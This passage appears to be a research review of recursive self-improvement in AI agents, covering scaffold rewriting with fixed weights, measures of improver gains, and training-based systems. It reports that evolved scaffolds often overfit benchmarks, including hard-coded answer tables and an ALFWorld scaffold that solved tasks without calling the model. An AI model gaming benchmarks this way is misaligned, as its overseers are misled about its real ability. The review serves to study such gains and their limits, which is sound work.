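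*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the improvement procedure among five agents, which analyse failures, retrieve material, allocate effort, propose changes and carry them out. A "meta-skill" contains the instructions for all five, and the same procedure rewrites it, more slowly than it rewrites the skills for ordinary tasks. The model's weights stay fixed. The system beat the unaided model by 23.5 and 16.1 points on two question-answering benchmarks and by 1.9 on a set of simulated household tasks. It also beat a version that rewrote only the ordinary skills and kept the improvement procedure fixed. That comparison does not show whether a late meta-skill would beat an early one from the same starting point.

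### A definition based on work

Points gained per term are an awkward measure of an improver, because 5 points may be easy to gain in one place and nearly impossible in another. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind instead asks how much work an improvement takes. The paper defines a system's *grasp* of a task as the performance it can reach at each level of work, with a fixed limit on outside information. The limit is necessary because a hint can replace a lot of computation. A system with a poor grasp may still reach the same result by *grind*, which means doing much more work.

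Improving a system is itself a task, so the definition applies to it too. Let w(S, δ) be the least work with which system S can produce a further improvement of size δ, given the same outside information. If S helps to produce a successor S′, Sunehag's *recursive gain* is positive when

w(S′, δ) < w(S, δ)

It is also positive if S′ can produce a larger improvement with the same resources and information. A single gain of this kind does not meet Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement, which requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

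By this standard, the second term of MetaRSI is a positive recursive gain, because the revised improver achieved more with the same budget. Sivia provides another, if its single learning history is typical. The comparison in AIDE² neither found a gain nor ruled one out. None of these studies shows a sequence of gains, because each made the matched comparison at only one point.

Savings cannot continue indefinitely if the improvements stay the same size. Suppose an improvement takes W units of work at first, and each successor needs only a fraction *q* of the work its predecessor needed. After *n* successors, the work is Wqⁿ. It cannot fall below some minimum *m*, because the system must at least write the change down and test it. The number of savings is therefore at most

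ln(W/m) / ln(1/q)

Most of AIDE²'s work was grading proposed rewrites, and in the main run it made about 14 proposals for each one it accepted. A perfect rewriter would need only one, so if grading were all of the work, the total could fall by a factor of 14 at most, which is fewer than four halvings. Reducing it further would require larger improvements or grading that takes less work, and the rewriter had no control over how the system graded its proposals.

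### Should improver gains grow or shrink?

The argument for growth starts with Good's observation that a better machine can also be better at designing machines. Tan and colleagues add a more practical argument that each round of improvement leaves behind failure reports, working scaffolds and tested conversion code that later rounds can reuse. Repairing the common failures also exposes rarer ones that they had hidden, which gives the next diagnosis better information. On this view, improvement takes fewer resources as the loop runs. Sunehag makes the related, more general point that the products of earlier work can save later work. For example, a chess program that has computed a table of endgames can look up a move that would otherwise take a long search.

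MetaRSI offers some support for this. In the run with a revised improver, 68% of the accepted changes to the improvement instructions were still in use one term later, compared with 38% in the other run. The revisions seem to have made later edits more durable, but reuse does not necessarily make gains compound. For that, what one round saves must help the next round find a larger saving. A table of endgames, for example, saves the same search each time someone consults it, but it does not make the next table easier to compute.

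The simplest argument for diminishing returns is that a search tends to find the easy improvements first, and many of those can be made only once, such as using the unused budget in STOP or fixing the wrong output format in *Hyperagents*. Tan and colleagues also argue that their three methods only rearrange abilities that the model already has, which makes the system "a *closed amplifier*". If the model can't do a task even occasionally, it can't write correct training examples of it. They conclude that every genuine gain requires information from outside the loop.

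That conclusion is less restrictive than it sounds, because test results count as outside information. A model that tries thousands of programs and learns which ones work can discover something it did not already know. The limit then depends on how often the model proposes something worth testing, and a better improver could raise that rate. But it is hard to see why the rate should keep rising each round as the easiest discoveries run out.

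Most trends measured so far suggest diminishing returns. ECG-RSI, one of the cases Chen and colleagues collected, improves the training data for models that read electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the error rate on the examples that guided it fell from 39.6% to 21.3%, but the gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4. In a test of agents that search for better training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best result ended with a worse one. These trends show that any improvement in the improvers was too small to offset the growing difficulty. By the argument from states A and B, however, trends in the product do not prove that the improvers themselves stopped improving.

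The history of research supports the same conclusion. Sunehag cites work by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress per year can still speed up if the amount of work grows faster than the difficulty. Developers and coding agents together submitted 7.38 billion sets of changes to the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Even if AI development accelerates this way, each improvement may require more total work than the one before. The human share of that work can fall at the same time, which could make the process feel self-propelling to the people involved.

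Tan and colleagues could test directly whether each revision helped more than the last by giving the improvers from the end of terms 2, 3 and 4 the same system that the first two improvers worked on in term 2. All five improvers would then have started from the same system, so their gains could be compared. With five runs for each added improver, the test would take 15 more terms, about a third of what the five-term experiment needed.

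## What recursion adds while the model's weights stay fixed

Most of the systems described so far finish a run with the same language model they started with. The code around the model can in principle do anything a computer can do, but the model still has to write that code.

### What code can make up for

Python can express any procedure that a computer can carry out, given enough time and memory, so fixed weights set no logical limit on what a scaffold can become. Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that if a problem is uncomputable with the resources a program has, no computable series of revisions will make it computable, even if the program also revises its improver. Training does not remove this limit, because a set of weights is a finite list of numbers that a program could include. Lu adds that the theorem does not limit how fast programs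 can improve in practice.

A scaffold can make its model unnecessary. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, using a model with only 0.8 billion weights. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and completed every task used in the search without calling the model. It used a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for jobs such as cooling something in the fridge. The small model's weights did not limit the result, but a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, had written the scaffold. Gödel Agent also got past its limits by calling stronger models.

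Without such help, the program is limited by what the model can write. In *Dalek*, a design for agents that build and copy themselves, Xie (2026) distinguishes what the model can write from what the computer can execute, and notes that installing new parts increases neither. A rewrite can still change how the program requests, tests, combines and remembers proposals.

If a model writes a working change 2% of the time, fifty independent proposals will include at least one working change 64% of the time, but the program has to recognise it. If it picks one of the fifty at random, it still succeeds only 2% of the time. If it uses a test that wrongly passes one bad change in 50, about half of the changes that pass will still be bad. Better tests therefore improve results with the same model, and so do better prompts. If including earlier error messages raises the success rate to 6%, the average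 wait for a working change falls from 50 calls to 17.

Storing partial results can save far more. Suppose a change needs three parts, and each part appears in 2% of proposals, independently of the others. All three appear together in 8 proposals per million, so the program would need 125,000 model calls on average to get them in one proposal. If it can recognise and store each part separately, it needs only about 91 calls on average to collect all three. But this works only if each part raises the score by itself. If the score stays at zero until all three are present, the program can't identify which parts to keep.

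Selection and memory don't help if the model almost never writes one of the parts an improvement needs. Adding new information to the prompt might help, because the success rate depends on the prompt as well as the weights. A page of documentation can make a rare proposal common. Recursion alone doesn't provide such information. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the Self-Taught Optimizer's loop made its improvers worse.

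Turing Post describes a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere of 1,338 attempts by AI agents to train other models. The agents ran the training competently but tested a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases. With two to eight times more computation, they did better on easier tasks but hardly any better on the hardest ones. A scaffold can require a change of approach, as AIDE₈₅ does every five steps, but the model still has to propose a good one.

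### Self-editing as extra computation

Yin and colleagues likened Gödel Agent's self-editing to extra work that a model does before it answers. If self-editing adds nothing more, a simpler way of using the same computation might do just as well, such as asking the model several times and choosing the best answer.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *test-time scaling*, which uses more computation on an answer and usually leaves no lasting change, from *test-time learning*, which changes the system's state, including its prompts or memory. A self-editing loop does both, because it uses computation on a search and keeps the code that the search produces. One can test whether that code is worth keeping by stopping the search and running the old and new scaffolds on new tasks with the same budget.

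Extra sampling also has limits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a comparison of 34 ways to use more computation on answers. The largest gain over step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times the computation.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling with scaffold rewriting at equal budgets. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method had five attempts per task. In one version of the experiment, the agents had no access to the tests that decide whether a solution works. In the other, they could use the tests for feedback and to select an answer.

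| Method | Solved without tests | At least one of five attempts passed, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Refining one solution repeatedly | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one scaffold shared by all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The scores are averages over the three models. In both versions, a simple method did best and the shared scaffold did worst. A single attempt with the original scaffold solved about 68% of the tasks. When the tests were available, a single attempt with the evolved shared scaffold solved 69.7%, only 2.1 points more than with the original, so most of its apparent gain came from having five attempts.

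A shared scaffold could still be worth the effort if it worked on later tasks without further search. Wang and colleagues evolved one on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The evolved scaffold averaged 63.2%, the same as the original.

That is a clear failure to generalise, but the search was very short. A budget of five covers the original scaffold and four rewrites, whereas AIDE²'s main run made 99 proposals. If AIDE² had stopped after four, it would have kept only the first of its seven accepted changes. The test was also small. Each scaffold made 204 attempts (34 tasks, three models and two runs), so the standard error of the difference could be nearly five points. The program doing the rewriting also never changed, so the experiment tests scaffold search in general, not recursion.

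### Where the gains come from

Ding and colleagues divide a scaffold's gain into three parts. They first give the original scaffold as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. Any improvement is the part due to extra computation. Next, they remove shortcuts from the evolved scaffold that work only on the benchmark, such as tables of answers. The resulting drop is the part due to overfitting. Whatever remains is the most that could be a general improvement:

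general improvement ≤ total gain − extra computation − overfitting

The analysis covered 25 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold-search method, 21 of which showed a statistically significant gain on the tasks used in the search. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving at most 32% for general improvement. The overfitting figure is a minimum because it includes only shortcuts that the audit found and could remove cleanly.

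The gains behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Nearly all the gains on ALFWorld came from overfitting. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, at least half of every significant gain remained after deducting the effects of overfitting and extra computation. But the remainder is only an upper bound on real improvement. In two of those cases, the audit found no overfitting or extra computation, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

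Scaffold changes did much better in long games. Wang and colleagues tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out the rules and goals by trying things. The score measures how efficiently an agent completes each level compared with people. Each agent had 2,000 actions per game and started with a well-engineered scaffold:

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
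|---|---|---|
| Its solution only | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its solution and memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its solution, memory, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote various tools, including some to compare successive images and mark routes. In one game, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to 100. In equal 12-hour runs on five strategy and simulation games, editable scaffolds also raised average scores by 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4. Both experiments limited actions or time rather than tokens, so token use may have differed.

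Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench tasks need little more than a command line, so a better scaffold adds little, whereas specialised tools are more useful in unfamiliar games. Task length probably matters too. A tool that takes as much effort to develop as 50 actions isn't worth building for a task of 20 actions, but it may save many times that effort in a game of 2,000.

The game results show that rewriting can be a better use of a budget than refining a solution, but they don't show that the new scaffolds work elsewhere. The best evidence that they do is AIDE²'s gains on held-out tasks. Both agents had the same dollar budget on each new task, so extra spending cannot explain why AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀. AIDE₀ also spent its budget refining its best solution, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the simple methods in the Terminal-Bench study. AIDE₈₅'s shorter prompts allowed more attempts,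 but the shorter prompts are a lasting improvement in the code because every later task benefits from them.

The equal budgets leave out the cost of finding the new scaffold. If the search costs C and the new scaffold saves c per task, the search pays for itself after C/c tasks. SICA's search cost roughly $7,000. If a search at that cost saved $2 per task, it would break even after 3,500 tasks.

### Recursion with a fixed improver

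Metaⁿ, which Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang introduced in August 2026, never rewrites its improver. The improver, Ω, works repeatedly on its own products, as Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026) explains. It begins with a solver that attempts some tasks. Ω reads the solver's code and the record of its attempts, then writes a second layer, which consists of a planning step that runs before the solver and a library of functions. The enlarged program attempts tasks again, and Ω uses its code and records to write a third layer. If ℓ₁ is the first layer, the rule is

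ℓ_{n+1} = Ω(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n, records of their attempts)

The process stops when adding layers no longer improves the score on validation tasks. An archive lets the system explore different chains of layers instead of committing to one.

Systems that edit themselves usually leave some of their editing code untouched to stay stable. Kim and colleagues avoid that problem by making only Ω's input grow. The layers took on different roles without being told to. For example, one chose a strategy and another sent each task to a suitable method.

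With two different language models, Metaⁿ outperformed earlier self-improving agents on all eight families of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, it was the only method to score above zero. Gödel Agent and OpenEvolve (an open-source version of Google DeepMind's program-evolving system AlphaEvolve) both scored zero. However, a score above zero can still be low, and a deep stack of layers can use far more computation than a single solver. The result supports Metaⁿ's design only to the extent that the other methods had comparable computing budgets.

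In the ablations, most of the gain from recursion came from the information each layer passed to the next. This suggests that an improver can benefit from reading more about earlier attempts even if its own code stays the same.

Recuris, a system that improves an agent's memory, provides similar evidence. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), two improvers that shared no code received the same information about failures. On 86 tasks, one raised the score by 11.9 points and the other by 10.5 and 9.3 in two runs. Both made the same repair in response to the same sixteen failures. The 95% interval allows either improver to be ahead by several points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the improver's code evidently mattered less here than the information it received.

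The transfer tests in *Hyperagents* seem to contradict this, because the rewritten meta agent made a very large difference. Yet one of the main changes to those meta agents was to add a summary of earlier results to their instructions. All three systems are therefore consistent with the explanation that, when the weights are fixed, much of the benefit of a better improver comes from giving the model better information. That would also help explain why gains shrink over successive rounds, since giving the model its earlier test results is a change that can be made only once.

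### Changing the weights as well

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that can also train its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the record of each attempt and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the model that does the task. The task model is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which the system trains by low-rank adaptation, as MetaRSI does. In all three experiments, the system began with scaffold changes and switched to training when progress stalled.

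| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold changes only | With training as well | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Writing a fast graphics-processor routine (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

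Training produced further gains on all three tasks, but it started from the best scaffold and used more computation. Hebbar and colleagues did not spend the same extra computation on more scaffold changes or more samples, so the comparison isn't at equal budgets. The 70.1% in the legal task is not a held-out score, because the training reward was the accuracy of the model's programs on the test cases.

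The graphics routine is the strongest case for training. Scaffold changes made it only 1.14 times as fast as the first version, and training then made it another 12 times faster. Extra sampling alone seems unlikely to explain such a large jump after a plateau. However, the scaffold-only result was still more than ten times slower than the previous best, so that search was a weak baseline. A stronger model with fixed weights might also have been able to use the necessary techniques from the start.

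In the gene-activity task, training led the model to add two lines that no earlier version had included, which round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative values. These lines look like the missing proposal in the 2% example, but a limited search can't show whether a proposal is rare or impossible. If the untrained model had a 2% chance of writing them, 20 attempts would all omit them two times out of three.

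Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training builds knowledge of a subject that no prompt or scaffold can supply, but their own legal experiment is evidence that this is too strong. While the language model's weights were still fixed, the system wrote a conventional text classifier, and accuracy reached 50.0%. The classifier learns from examples which short sequences of characters go with each charge. A scaffold can thus learn a subject by training a smaller model of its own, although its designer still has to come up with the idea.

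The boundary between editing code and editing weights is also becoming less clear. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes programs that change its own weights directly, instead of choosing data for a standard training method. The system accepts an edit only if it passes a fixed test on problems withheld from the model, a precaution borrowed from AIDE².

### What scaffold-only recursion offers in return

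Scaffold changes are easier to inspect than changes to weights. Ding and colleagues could find a hard-coded table of answers, remove it and measure how much the score fell. If training had taught a model the same shortcut, it would be spread over many weights, and no one could simply delete it. Readable code makes an audit possible, but people can still miss its faults, as the many inactive rules in these systems show.

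Such changes are also quick to make and undo. *MetaRSI / RSI2* notes that an edit to the scaffold takes effect immediately, requires no training, and can be undone by restoring a file. Ren and colleagues describe training as slower but more stable, with gains that carry over to many tasks. Training can also be less expensive in the long run, because a scaffold's instructions take up space in the prompt in every model call, while behavior trained into the weights doesn't require those instructions.

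Many people can change only the scaffold, because some companies offer their strongest models through an interface without releasing the weights. The ARC-AGI-3 agents improved substantially with two such models. A scaffold can also be reused with a new model, whereas trained adjustments fit only the model they were made for. But the new model may not benefit from the old scaffold. On MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ gave Claude Fable 5 no measurable advantage over AIDE₀.
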